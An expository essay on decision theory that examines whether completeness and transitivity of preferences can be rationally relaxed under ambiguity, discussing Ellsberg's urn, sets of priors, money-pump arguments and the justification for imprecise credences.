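# Whether completeness and transitivity can be rationally relaxed under ambiguity

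## Preferences, ambiguity and the two axioms

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and values should bear on her choices. In its standard model, subjective expected utility, a rational agent assigns one probability to every event and one number to every outcome, and prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average. The model requires that she can rank any two options (completeness) and that if she ranks f above g and g above h, she also ranks f above h (transitivity). Economists usually treat both as conditions of rationality.

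Economists call a situation ambiguous when the available information does not fix a single probability. An agent in such a situation may take several probabilities seriously, and one option may be better than another under some of them but worse under others. It is then no longer obvious that she must rank the two options (completeness), or that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C (transitivity).

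### Acts and preferences

Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, start from a set of states of the world, exactly one of which is true, and a set of consequences. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. For example, a bet on a horse assigns 100 to every state where the horse wins and 0 to the rest. A constant act assigns the same consequence to every state, such as a sure 50. Constant acts are useful for comparison because an agent can judge them without having an opinion about the states.

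The basic relation between acts is weak preference. The notation f ≽ g means that the agent regards f as at least as good as g. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has the usual definitions of the other two relations in terms of this one:

- Strict preference, f ≻ g: f ≽ g, and it is not the case that g ≽ f.
- Indifference, f ∼ g: f ≽ g and g ≽ f.

That leaves the case where neither f ≽ g nor g ≽ f. The philosopher Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this a preferential gap. The two axioms now take one line each:

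- Completeness: for all f and g, f ≽ g or g ≽ f.
- Transitivity: for all f, g and h, if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.

Completeness rules out preferential gaps. When there are finitely many options, preferences satisfy both axioms exactly when each option can be given a number so that a higher number always means the option is preferred and an equal number always means indifference. The options then form a single ranking, possibly with ties, but without cycles or gaps.

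The strength of the completeness axiom depends on what a preference is. Many economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. An agent facing two options must end up with one of them, so completeness holds automatically on this reading. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices. An agent can then pick an option without having judged it at least as good as the other, so completeness becomes a constraint that someone might reasonably reject. The dispute over relaxing completeness makes sense only on this second reading.

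### Telling a tie from a gap

Neither an indifferent agent nor an agent with a preferential gap prefers one option to the other. The definitions alone do not make the difference between indifference and a gap matter in practice. Gustafsson observes that if an agent satisfies expected utility theory, replacing all her indifferences with gaps would not make her easier to exploit.

What separates the two is how they respond to small changes. A sweetening of an option is a version that is slightly better in one respect and otherwise the same; a souring is slightly worse in one respect. If an agent is indifferent between two identical banknotes, a penny added to either one settles the matter. Now take a case from the philosopher Ruth Chang, which Raleigh (2023), in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, uses as his main example. Someone compares a career in law with a career in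 philosophy and finds neither better. Add $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. The improved legal career is clearly better than the original legal career, yet it may still not seem better than the philosophical one. A small improvement breaks a tie but can leave a gap open. (A large one might well close it.)

The reasoning behind the test deserves a slower look, because it uses one of the axioms in dispute. Call the legal career a, the philosophical career b, and the improved legal career a⁺. The agent makes three judgements:

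1. Neither a ≻ b nor b ≻ a.
2. a⁺ ≻ a.
3. It is not the case that a⁺ ≻ b.

Suppose that she were indifferent between a and b. Then a⁺ is better than a, a is as good as b, and transitivity yields a⁺ ≻ b. That contradicts the third judgement, so she is not indifferent, and her preferences have a gap between a and b. But Raleigh points out that the argument can be reversed. If we assume completeness instead of transitivity, she must be indifferent between the two careers, since she strictly prefers neither. Transitivity then fails, because a⁺ ≻ a and a ∼ b but not a⁺ ≻ b.

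So the three judgements are inconsistent with the two axioms taken together, but they don't settle which axiom to give up. An orthodox theorist can also reject the judgements. Raleigh cites Donald Regan's view that a fully rational person would never hold all three, and would conclude only that she is unsure how the careers compare. The small-improvement test detects incompleteness when an agent's preferences are transitive, but if they may not be, the same pattern could equally be intransitive indifference.

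The career choice is hard because salary and intellectual life are difficult to weigh against each other, even when the agent knows all the facts. That difficulty comes from her values, whereas ambiguity makes comparisons hard through her beliefs. To separate the two, the economists Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, assume that the agent can rank all constant acts, such as a sure 60 and a sure 40. If she cannot rank a bet against a sure sum, the reason must then lie in her beliefs about the states.

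### Independence and expected utility

A third axiom, independence, concerns mixtures of acts. Nakamura and Yanagita let the outcome of an act in a given state be a lottery with known chances, which makes it possible to mix two acts state by state. The mixture αf + (1−α)h has, in each state, the outcome of f with chance α and the outcome of h with chance 1−α. One can picture a coin of known bias that decides which of the two acts the agent ends up holding. Independence is then the condition that mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportion, never changes how the agent ranks them. Whatever the acts f, g and h, and whatever chance α above 0 and below 1 the coin has,

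αf + (1−α)h ≽ αg + (1−α)h exactly when f ≽ g.

The rationale is that if the coin lands on h's side, the agent gets h whichever mixture she picked. Her choice matters only if the coin lands on the other side, where it determines whether she gets f or g.

Subjective expected utility combines the axioms in one formula. There is a utility function u and a single probability distribution p over the states such that

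f ≽ g if and only if Σ p(s)·u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)·u(g(s)),

where both sums run over all the states s. Each act receives one number. Any two numbers compare, and "at least as large as" chains, so an agent who fits the formula satisfies completeness and transitivity automatically. She satisfies independence too, because averages respect mixing.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage instead started from postulates about preferences between acts, the first of which requires a complete and transitive ordering, and derived both probabilities and utilities from them. If an agent's preferences satisfy the postulates, an observer can work out from her bets which probabilities she acts on, even if she has no numbers in mind. But if her bets fit no probability, she must be violating some postulate.

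### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg found bets of this sort. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he asked readers to imagine an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the agent considers four bets, with payoffs in dollars.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
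| I | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| II | 0 | 100 | 0 | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| III | 100 | 0 | 100 | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2/3 |

The agent first chooses between I and II, then between III and IV. Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer I to II and IV to III. In each pair they take the bet whose chance of winning they know.

No single assignment of probabilities fits these choices. Suppose the agent maximises expected utility, prefers 100 to 0, and gives red, black and yellow the probabilities r, b and y. Her preference for I over II then requires r > b. Her preference for IV over III requires b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r and contradicts the first inequality. Changing the utility of money does not remove the contradiction, because the argument's only assumption about utility is that 100 is better than 0. The less common opposite pattern, II over I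 and III over IV, produces the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed.

Ellsberg put the bets to colleagues, including several leading theorists of the day, and invited them to reconsider their choices in light of the axioms. Some changed their choices to fit the axioms or had never violated them. Others, including Savage himself, stood by their choices after reflection, which suggests that the choices were not just slips. These were hypothetical questions put to a small and unusual group, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) lists later experiments in which the pattern was rarer than people generally suppose. But even if the pattern is rare, the normative puzzle requires only that a thoughtful person could choose this way and stand by it.

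Ellsberg traced the choices to the quality of the agent's information. She knows that a third of the balls are red and can rule out any distribution that conflicts with this, but she does not know enough to settle on one distribution. The remaining distributions assign probability 1/3 to red, λ to black and 2/3 − λ to yellow, where λ is between 0 and 2/3. These are now called her set of priors, the probability distributions that she takes seriously.

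The usual choices in the urn example violate neither completeness nor transitivity, although people sometimes cite the urn as refuting the whole of the standard theory. The agent has a definite preference within each pair, so her choices don't reveal incompleteness. Transitivity constrains chains of preferences, and her preferences for I over II and IV over III don't form a chain because they have no act in common. A complete and transitive ranking can contain both choices. For example, the maxmin rule values each bet by its lowest expected payoff over the set of priors, which gives 33⅓ for I, 0 for II, 33⅓ for III and 66⅔ for IV. Bet IV comes first, I and III tie, and II comes last.

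The usual choices, I over II and IV over III, violate the independence axiom. A half-and-half mixture of I with Y, a bet that pays 100 on yellow and 0 otherwise, gives an even chance of 100 if the ball is red or yellow and nothing if it is black. A half-and-half mixture of III with a sure 0 gives exactly the same. Likewise, mixing II with Y is equivalent to mixing IV with a sure 0. An agent who prefers I to II and respects independence must therefore prefer the first mixture to the second and so, by independence again, prefer III to IV. Savage's theory has no such mixtures, but in it the same choices violate the sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same payoff in some event, changing that common payoff should not change their ranking. Bets I and II both pay 0 on yellow, and raising that payoff to 100 turns them into III and IV.

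Portfolio choices can illustrate the same point without direct comparisons between bets. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) consider a person who divides her wealth among three securities, each of which pays in only one state. She knows that one state has probability 1/3 and that the other two share the remaining 2/3 in an unknown split. Suppose the known-probability security costs more than the cheaper ambiguous one, but she buys more of it, and that she does the same after the two ambiguous securities swap prices. Her purchases imply that each ambiguous state has a probability below 1/3, which is impossible because the two probabilities add up to 2/3. Yet she could not have afforded either portfolio at the prices where she bought the other. Her purchases therefore reveal no conflicting preferences between the two portfolios, and they are consistent with maximising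 a single utility function, and hence with a complete and transitive ranking.

An agent facing ambiguity can keep both completeness and transitivity by giving up independence. The two axioms may fail when she keeps independence and compares acts prior by prior, without first reducing each act to a single value.

### A bet on E

The simplest example that shows the danger has one uncertain event, E, and a bet that pays 100 if E occurs and 0 otherwise. The agent's priors for E run from 0.3 to 0.7. She could have these priors if E were the drawing of a winning ball from an urn of 100, where 30 balls win, 30 lose, and the other 40 are an unknown mixture. Her utility is linear in money, so each extra unit is worth the same to her and she is risk-neutral. If she hesitates, it is because of the ambiguity.

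Under a prior that gives E probability p, the bet has an expected value of 100 × p. Over the whole set of priors, the expected value runs from 30 to 70. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on imprecise probabilities compares the set of priors to a committee, in which each prior is one member's opinion and the committee as a whole represents the agent's beliefs. The most pessimistic member values the bet at 30 and the most optimistic at 70.

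To see where the committee agrees about two acts, one has to compare them under each prior, because their ranges of values don't show how the acts compare prior by prior. Adding 1 to both of the bet's payoffs moves its range from 30–70 to 31–71. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, yet every member of the committee values the new bet exactly 1 higher. The opposite bet, which pays 100 if E does not occur, has the same 30–70 range as the original, but the member who values one at 30 values the other at 70, and a person who holds both is sure to receive 100.

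Some comparisons are easy, because the bet is better than a sure 20 and worse than a sure 80 on every prior. Comparisons with a sure 40 or a sure 60 depend on the prior. The bet is better than 40 if the prior is above 0.4 and worse if it is below, and the same holds for 60 at 0.6. The agent plainly prefers a sure 60 to a sure 40, since that comparison doesn't depend on the prior.

If she requires all her priors to agree (the unanimity rule), she does not rank the bet against either the sure 40 or the sure 60, so completeness fails. As in the example of the two careers, an improvement does not settle the comparison, even though the sure amount rises by 20. If she requires only one prior to support a ranking (the justifiability rule), then 40 is at least as good as the bet, and the bet is at least as good as 60. Transitivity would then require her to hold that 40 is at least as good as 60,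 which she denies, so transitivity fails.

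## The standard case for completeness and transitivity

An agent who compares the bet on E with sure sums violates completeness under the unanimity rule and transitivity under the justifiability rule. Whether this makes her irrational depends on why anyone should obey the axioms. Their defenders point out that preferences that obey them can be represented by a utility function, that everyone has to choose in the end, and that a trader could get money for nothing from someone with cyclic preferences.

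### Utility functions

On a finite set of options, a utility function can represent an agent's preferences exactly when they are complete and transitive. Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, explains why with a sheet of lined paper. Jill writes down all her options, putting those she prefers on higher lines and those she is indifferent between on the same line. Completeness ensures that every option has a place on the page, and transitivity ensures that no option has to appear on two lines. She can then number the lines however she likes, as long as higher lines get higher numbers. These numbers are her utility function, which records where each option stands in her ranking and doesn't measure pleasure or anything else she might want more of.

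The agent with the bet on E can't fill in such a page. She writes the sure 60 above the sure 40, but the bet is better than each sum under some priors and worse under others. Under the unanimity rule, she can't rank the bet against either sum, so she has nowhere to put it. Under the justifiability rule, she is indifferent between the bet and each sum, so it belongs on both lines.

A utility function lets an economist find the best of a thousand options by looking for the highest number, without comparing them in pairs, but that doesn't show that a rational agent must have one. The function exists exactly when the preferences satisfy the axioms, so someone who doubts that she has to rank every pair of options has the same reason to doubt that she needs a utility function.

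Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, imagine how a theorist might use the theorem to advise someone. He asks whether she would like her preferences to be transitive. If she agrees, and her preferences are also complete, he shows her the theorem and suggests that she estimate her utility function. She accepts the axioms before she sees the theorem, which gives her no new reason to accept them. It also leaves most of her problem unsolved, because it doesn't specify which utility function or probabilities to use.

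Incomplete preferences can have a mathematical representation too. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, represent them with sets of probabilities and utility functions, where the standard theory has one of each. This is less convenient for the theorist, but that doesn't make the agent irrational. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, denies that there is one true theory of rationality that could settle whether transitivity is correct, and thinks that its role should depend on the purpose of the model. On that view, only its usefulness can support transitivity, and that justifies using the axiom in some models but not in others.

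### Choosing without a preference

According to Gilboa and colleagues, the standard justification for completeness is that "eventually, a decision will be made". An official who can't rank two environmental policies must still adopt one of them or leave things as they are. If whatever she does reveals her preference, then she already had a preference before she chose.

This argument works only if choosing an option is the same as preferring it, but people can choose an option they don't prefer. Hausman gives the case of someone who prefers x to y but takes y because she wrongly believes that x is not available. Under ambiguity, this can happen without any mistaken belief. Someone who must take either the bet on E or a sure 40 may decide out of habit or by tossing a coin.

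If "preference" just means what people choose, completeness follows almost automatically, but transitivity becomes much harder to defend. Suppose the agent takes 40 over the bet on Monday, the bet over 60 on Tuesday, and 60 over 40 on Wednesday. She can defend each choice, since a low prior supports Monday's, a high prior supports Tuesday's, and every prior supports Wednesday's. But if these choices are her preferences, they form a cycle and violate transitivity. If her preferences are her considered judgements, transitivity is plausible, but she may not have a judgement about every pair. The economist Michael Mandler states this dilemma in the subtitle of *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001): "rationality implies completeness or transitivity but not both".

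The argument is still right that an agent with incomplete preferences needs some sensible way of choosing when her preferences don't rank her options, though this is a different demand from having a preference about everything. Gilboa and colleagues worry that a theory of well-founded preferences might have little to do with what the agent actually does, and that her decisions could be foolish even if every preference she holds is impeccable. They therefore give her a second, complete relation to describe her choices, and keep the incomplete one for the judgements that she could defend to others.

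Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to the standard theory of choice between lotteries, but without assuming that any two options are comparable. He thought that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory (quoted in Lederman (2023), *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). Other axioms also fail to describe real people, but he found this one hard to accept even as an ideal, and asked whether rationality demands a definite comparison between all possible lotteries.

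In one of his examples, someone compares a cup of cocoa with a lottery that gives her either coffee or tea. She prefers the cocoa if coffee is very likely and the lottery if tea is very likely. There need not be an exact probability at which her preference switches and she is indifferent. Over a whole range of probabilities, she may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them.

A defender of completeness could reply that nobody has to store an opinion about every pair of lotteries. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one were to compare them. A person could then have complete preferences without storing them all, just as a pocket calculator can work out the sum of any pair of numbers without storing every sum.

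This is a good answer to the worry that completeness is too demanding for a finite mind, but it doesn't answer Aumann, whose drinker has made the comparison and found no ranking. The agent with the bet on E is in the same position: she has calculated its expected value under each of her priors, and it beats a sure 40 under some but not others. More calculation won't help her. Gustafsson would count this as a real gap, which is why he offers a separate money pump against preferential gaps.

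Hausman also sees nothing irrational in being unable to rank some options. He suggests treating completeness as a boundary condition. On this view, if someone can't compare her options, she can't choose between them for reasons, so the theory of rational choice doesn't apply to her. That seems too strong for someone who can compare some of her options but not others. If her options are the bet, a sure 40 and a sure 20, she has an excellent reason to reject the 20, because both of the others are better under every prior.

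### Three contracts and a greedy dean

Money-pump arguments aim to show more than usefulness. The best-known example comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), who credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments* with a dean who takes bribes. A candidate for a job is considering three contracts:

- A: full professor, at $5,000.
- B: associate professor, at $5,500.
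- C: assistant professor, at $6,000.

When two salaries are close, she goes by prestige, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But C pays a lot more than A, so she prefers C to A. Her preferences are therefore cyclic (A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A).

She starts with contract A. The dean offers her C instead for $20, and she pays because she prefers C to A. She then pays another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

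But this works only if she considers each offer without looking ahead. Suppose she knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers, and that he will stop if she refuses one. She can then use backward induction, which means predicting her last choice first and working back from it. If she held B, she would pay to get A. So when the dean offers her B in exchange for C, accepting would leave her with A after paying $60 in total, while refusing would leave her with C after paying only $20. She prefers C to A, so she refuses. Knowing this, she accepts the first offer and ends up as an assistant professor who has paid $20. She has paid for something she prefers to her original contract, so nobody has exploited her.

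A convincing money pump has to work on an agent who knows the whole sequence of offers in advance. Gustafsson rules out saving the argument by hiding the later offers from her, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality.

### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson's preferred version, which he developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz, puts the payment at the start. The candidate again holds contract A. The dean will make up to three offers, but this time he leaves as soon as she accepts one. If she refuses them all, she keeps A for free. A⁻ denotes contract A with $20 less, which we assume she still prefers to B.

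| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Where refusing would lead | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | Offer 2 | B | Accepts |
| 2 | B | Offer 3 | C | Accepts |
| 3 | C | She keeps A | A | Accepts |

She reasons from the bottom row up. At offer 3 she would choose C over A. Refusing offer 2 would therefore get her C, but she prefers B. Refusing offer 1 would therefore get her B, but she prefers A⁻. Because she foresees these choices, she pays the dean $20 at offer 1 for the contract she already had.

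A well-known weakness of backward induction is that the agent must predict what she would do at points she could reach only by making a mistake, and it isn't obvious that she should trust herself to be rational after a mistake. Gustafsson avoids this problem with a proof by contradiction, which assumes only that she is rational, and expects to be rational, at points she can reach without an irrational choice.

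1. Suppose she could reach all three offers without an irrational choice. She would then accept C at offer 3. At offer 2 she would foresee this, and refusing B would be irrational because she prefers B to C. But she has to refuse B to reach offer 3, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose she could at least reach offer 2 without an irrational choice. By the previous step, refusing there would be irrational, so she would accept B. At offer 1 she would foresee this, and refusing A⁻ would be irrational because she prefers A⁻ to B. But she has to refuse A⁻ to reach offer 2, which is again a contradiction.

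So refusing the very first offer is irrational for her, and the argument never had to trust her judgement after a mistake.

### What the argument assumes

Some of the assumptions are modest. The candidate must prefer A to B enough to pay a small sum to have A instead, and it must be irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. Gustafsson also assumes that if certain preferences would force someone into irrationality in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. On that assumption, it doesn't matter that such deans are rare, since a person shouldn't count as rational just because she was lucky enough never to meet one.

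The most important assumption is Decision-Tree Separability, which states that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. If the candidate reaches offer 3, all that matters is whether she prefers C or A, not that she has already turned down A⁻ and B or that she once planned to keep A. Without this assumption, the bottom row of the table could be wrong, and the rest of the reasoning depends on that row.

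One might object that the candidate isn't irrational to pay, since A⁻ is the best she can get given her later choices. Gustafsson agrees, but he thinks her preferences are at fault, because only their cyclic structure prevents her from relying on herself to refuse all three offers.

Arif Ahmed proposes that she follow a more cautious policy of avoiding, where she can, any option that might lead to an outcome she wouldn't pick from the full menu. She wouldn't pick A⁻ with A on the menu for free, so she refuses the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still applies to her, because she can foresee that refusing leads to B, which she likes less than A⁻. He also constructs a more elaborate pump with chance events, where both accepting and refusing lead to outcomes she wouldn't pick from the full menu, so Ahmed's policy can't require her to refuse.

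### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen and others reject Decision-Tree Separability itself. A resolute agent makes a plan and carries it out, even if she would have chosen differently without the plan. The candidate could decide at the start to refuse all three offers, and then refuse them as planned, keeping A and her $20.

Gustafsson argues that this stops sounding attractive once one asks how she does it. She might stick to the plan even though she prefers C when the dean offers it. But her preferences at that moment are supposed to reflect everything she cares about, so she would be acting against her own overall judgement. David Gauthier defends such a choice by arguing that carrying out the plan gets her something better than she would have got without a plan. Gustafsson replies that this comparison is no longer relevant by offer 3, because the alternative to following the plan is now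 C, which she prefers.

She might instead change her preferences when she makes the plan, so that C no longer tempts her. That would save her money, but only by giving up her cyclic preferences, as the argument says a rational person would. Or she might make herself unable to accept beforehand. The original problem doesn't contain that option, and if one adds it, one can also make it too expensive to be worth taking.

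These replies are persuasive for cyclic preferences, because at offer 3 the resolute candidate has to turn down something she strictly prefers. They have less force when she merely lacks a preference for abandoning her plan, because she can then stick to it without acting against any preference. Gustafsson notes that this milder policy doesn't help against the Upfront Money Pump, but that it would block his argument against preferential gaps if rationality required it.

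### Describing the outcomes more finely

The candidate could also say that the table misdescribes her options. She prefers A⁻ to B in general, but she doesn't prefer "A⁻ when I could have had A for free" to B. If she really cares about this difference, she can refuse the first offer without going against her preferences.

If there were no limit on such redescriptions, nobody could ever violate transitivity. Hausman imagines Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Jack can split x into "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z". He then prefers the first version of x to y, y to z, and z to the second version of x, so his preferences no longer form a cycle. To prevent this, John Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson adopts a similar principle, on which two outcomes count as the same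 exactly when rationality requires indifference between them.

The dispute then moves to what a person can reasonably care about. Gustafsson thinks it's irrational to care about having been money-pumped for its own sake. Once A is out of reach, losing it is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect what she does next. But he thinks the past can sometimes matter. In an example from Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either to have it, but she prefers to toss a coin. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers that Abigail get the treat. Gustafsson accepts this preference as reasonable because Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly.

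Gustafsson's restriction therefore allows a fair coin toss, but not a missed chance to keep one's money, to change the value of an outcome. This is plausible, but logic and consistency don't require it. Gustafsson acknowledges that the restriction departs from a purely formal decision theory, which would let people care about whatever they like. The argument against cycles is strong for anyone who shares his view of sunk costs, and few people would want to defend the candidate's preferences by citing a special dislike of having been exploited.

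### From cycles to full transitivity

Even if the argument succeeds, it only rules out cycles of strict preference, and neither rule for comparing acts with several priors produces any. Under the justifiability rule, an agent strictly prefers f to g only if g is not at least as good under any prior, so f must have the higher expected utility under all of them. A cycle of such preferences would require an act to have a higher expected utility than itself. A similar argument applies to the unanimity rule. What the justifiability rule does produce is a pattern with one strict preference and two indifferences:

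60 ≻ 40, 40 ∼ the bet on E, and the bet on E ∼ 60.

This violates transitivity, but the Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on it. Suppose she holds a sure 60 and the dean offers her 59, then 40, then the bet. At the last offer she is indifferent between the bet and 60, so she might take either. When the dean offers 40, she refuses, because refusing will get her either 60, which is better than 40, or the bet, which is no worse. She refuses 59 at the start for the same reason, so she never pays.

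Intransitive indifference can also arise without ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a person may be indifferent between each cup and the next but still prefer the unsweetened first cup to the very sweet last one.

Some philosophers think that the meaning of comparative words already rules out intransitivity. Hausman reports that Broome derives transitivity from the logic of comparatives such as "better than". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument from Davidson, who compared preference with length and argued that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring length could mean. This is convincing when there is a single scale, but "at least as good under some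 prior" involves one scale for each prior. If three people measure a row of children and disagree, "at least as tall according to someone" needn't be transitive either, but it is still meaningful.

Gustafsson tries to close the gap by turning indifferences into strict preferences. He assumes that if an agent is indifferent between two options, making one slightly worse leads her to prefer the other. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in her coffee, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. Where she tastes no difference, a small price difference should decide, so she prefers one lump to two lumps at an extra cent, and two lumps at an extra cent to three lumps at two extra cents. But she also prefers three lumps at two extra cents to one lump. Her strict preferences therefore form a cycle, and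 the dean can use the Upfront Money Pump on her.

For the coffee drinker this is a good argument. The agent with the bet on E is different, because a small change doesn't break her indifference. She is indifferent between the bet and every sure sum from 30 to 70, including both 59 and 60. Gustafsson concedes that his assumption is a special case of transitivity, so it partly presupposes what he wants to prove. He considers someone who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remains indifferent when the trip to Boston costs a dollar. He replies that such indifference behaves just like a preferential gap, so a version of his money pump against gaps would apply to it. The case against this kind of intransitivity is then only as good as the case against incompleteness.

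He also has an argument that doesn't rely on small changes. It uses a dominance principle, under which an agent should prefer one gamble to another if the first gives something at least as good in every event and something better in an event with positive probability. For the bet on E, the argument needs three gambles on the roll of a fair die.

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
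| G1 | 60 | 40 | the bet on E |
| G2 | 40 | the bet on E | 60 |
| G3 | the bet on E | 60 | 40 |

If the die shows 1 or 2, G1 gives 60 and G2 gives only 40. If it shows 3 or 4, G1 gives 40 and G2 gives the bet, and she regards 40 as at least as good as the bet. If it shows 5 or 6, G1 gives the bet and G2 gives 60, and she regards the bet as at least as good as 60. By dominance, she should prefer G1 to G2. The same reasoning leads her to prefer G2 to G3 and G3 to G1, so she has a strict cycle after all.

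But an agent who follows the justifiability rule has no such cycle. Each gamble gives her an equal chance of 60, 40 and the bet, so under a prior that gives E probability p, all three have the expected value (100 + 100p)/3. She is therefore indifferent between them and has to reject the dominance principle. This counts against the rule, since the principle looks very plausible. Gustafsson mentions a weaker version that compares only final outcomes, state by state. The agent can accept that version, but it would establish transitivity only for sure outcomes, where her preferences are already transitive.

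She can at least explain why she rejects the stronger principle. She regards 40 as at least as good as the bet because some of her priors for E are 0.4 or lower, and the bet as at least as good as 60 because others are 0.6 or higher. The argument for preferring G1 to G2 uses both judgements, although no single prior supports both.

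## Does difficulty in predicting justify holding several probabilities?

An agent with a single prior for E would have one value for the bet and could rank it against every sure sum. Whether an agent may relax either axiom therefore depends on whether a rational person would hold a range of probabilities for E, from 0.3 to 0.7.

Nakamura and Yanagita explain violations of the two axioms by "the difficulty of forming accurate predictions about ambiguous events". Difficulty in predicting doesn't by itself justify holding several probabilities. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, yet anyone who knows that the coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half. The difficulty has to lie in settling on a probability, which can happen because either the agent or her evidence is limited.

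### An excuse or a justification

Suppose a bet pays 100 if at least one six comes up in four rolls of a fair die. The agent has enough information to calculate the probability, which is about 0.52. If she can't do the calculation in her head, she may only be able to say that the probability is between 0.4 and 0.7. She can be excused for giving a range, but it still falls short of the precision her information allows, and she should replace it with the right number once she has a calculator.

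A calculator would not help her with the urn used for the bet on E, because she has no information about how many of its 40 unknown balls win. If her evidence really supports no single probability, a reasoner with unlimited time and memory would have the same range of probabilities. The range is then justified, and replacing it with a single number would be a mistake.

If difficulty in predicting excuses people for holding several probabilities but doesn't justify it, economists have a good reason to model real people with incomplete or intransitive preferences, but completeness and transitivity remain ideals. Only a justification would show that an ideally rational agent may violate these axioms.

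The literature often doesn't distinguish difficulty in predicting from a justification for holding several probabilities. Blume and colleagues, whose theory allows for reasoners with limited resources, follow the economist David Schmeidler in reading a set of probabilities as a lack of confidence in one's judgements of likelihood. That lack of confidence could come from either the difficulty or a justification. Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, write that an agent who lacks information may be "unable, or unwilling" to decide between some options. In one of their examples, a committee of experts can't determine whether the market for smartphones or for tablets will grow faster, because their data on customers are insufficient or conflicting. This is closer to a justification, since the difficulty comes from the data.

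The excuse is also a rather poor defence of sets of priors, because a set of probabilities is harder to keep track of than a single one. Topey (2012), in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, quotes a reply from the philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of such sets. Joyce thinks that a person only has to keep track of her explicit judgements, for example that one event is likelier than another, and that the set is a theorist's summary of them. Alon and Lehrer prove that, even if she can't compare every pair of events, her judgements that one event is at least as likely as another can be summarised this way if they meet certain conditions. There is then a set of priors such that she judges A at least as likely as B exactly when every prior in the set gives A at least as high a probability as B.

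But the conditions are demanding. For instance, if she judges rain at least as likely as snow, she must also judge "rain or fog" at least as likely as "snow or fog" (assuming that only one of the three can happen), and similar requirements apply to long lists of comparisons. Someone who is confused or short of time will often violate these conditions, so a set of priors describes them less well than it describes a careful reasoner with poor evidence.

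### Matching beliefs to the evidence

The usual justification is that beliefs should be no more definite than the evidence for them. Elga (2010) rejects the conclusion in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* but collects statements of the view. Isaac Levi wrote that a precise judgement can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence, and Scott Sturgeon wrote that fuzzy evidence warrants at best a fuzzy attitude.

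*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017) presents Joyce's version with two coins. An agent knows that one coin is fair. She knows only that the other, the mystery coin, has a chance of landing heads between 0.05 and 0.95. Everyone agrees that her credence (her degree of belief) in heads should be 0.5 for the fair coin. Joyce argues that her credence for the mystery coin should be the whole range from 0.05 to 0.95, and that if she settles on 0.5 she acts as if she had some reason to rule out the other chances.

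That accusation is too quick, because she may settle on 0.5 as the average of the possible chances without believing that the coin is fair. But to take an average, she has to decide how likely each chance is. If she spreads her credence evenly, she is 50% confident that the chance is above 0.5 and about 11% confident that it is between 0.45 and 0.55. Her evidence doesn't support these figures either, so taking the average leaves her with many unsupported probabilities instead of one.

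Joyce also uses the width of the range as a rough measure of how specific the evidence is. The width is 0 for the fair coin, 0.4 for E and 0.9 for the mystery coin. The set doesn't have to include every value in the range. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, imagine someone who finds a coin near a factory that makes only two kinds, with chances of heads of 1/4 and 3/4. Her set should contain just those two values. Leaving out the values in between makes no difference to the unanimity and justifiability rules. Expected utility changes linearly with the probability, so if two acts rank the same way at both ends of a range, they rank that way everywhere in between.

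A defender of single priors can reply that an agent's single prior already reflects the quality of her evidence in how it responds to new evidence. If an agent knows that a coin is fair and sees it land heads ten times in a row, her credence in heads on the next toss stays at 0.5. If she had known nothing about the coin's bias and had spread her credence evenly over all chances of heads from 0 to 1, the same ten heads would raise it from 0.5 to 11/12.

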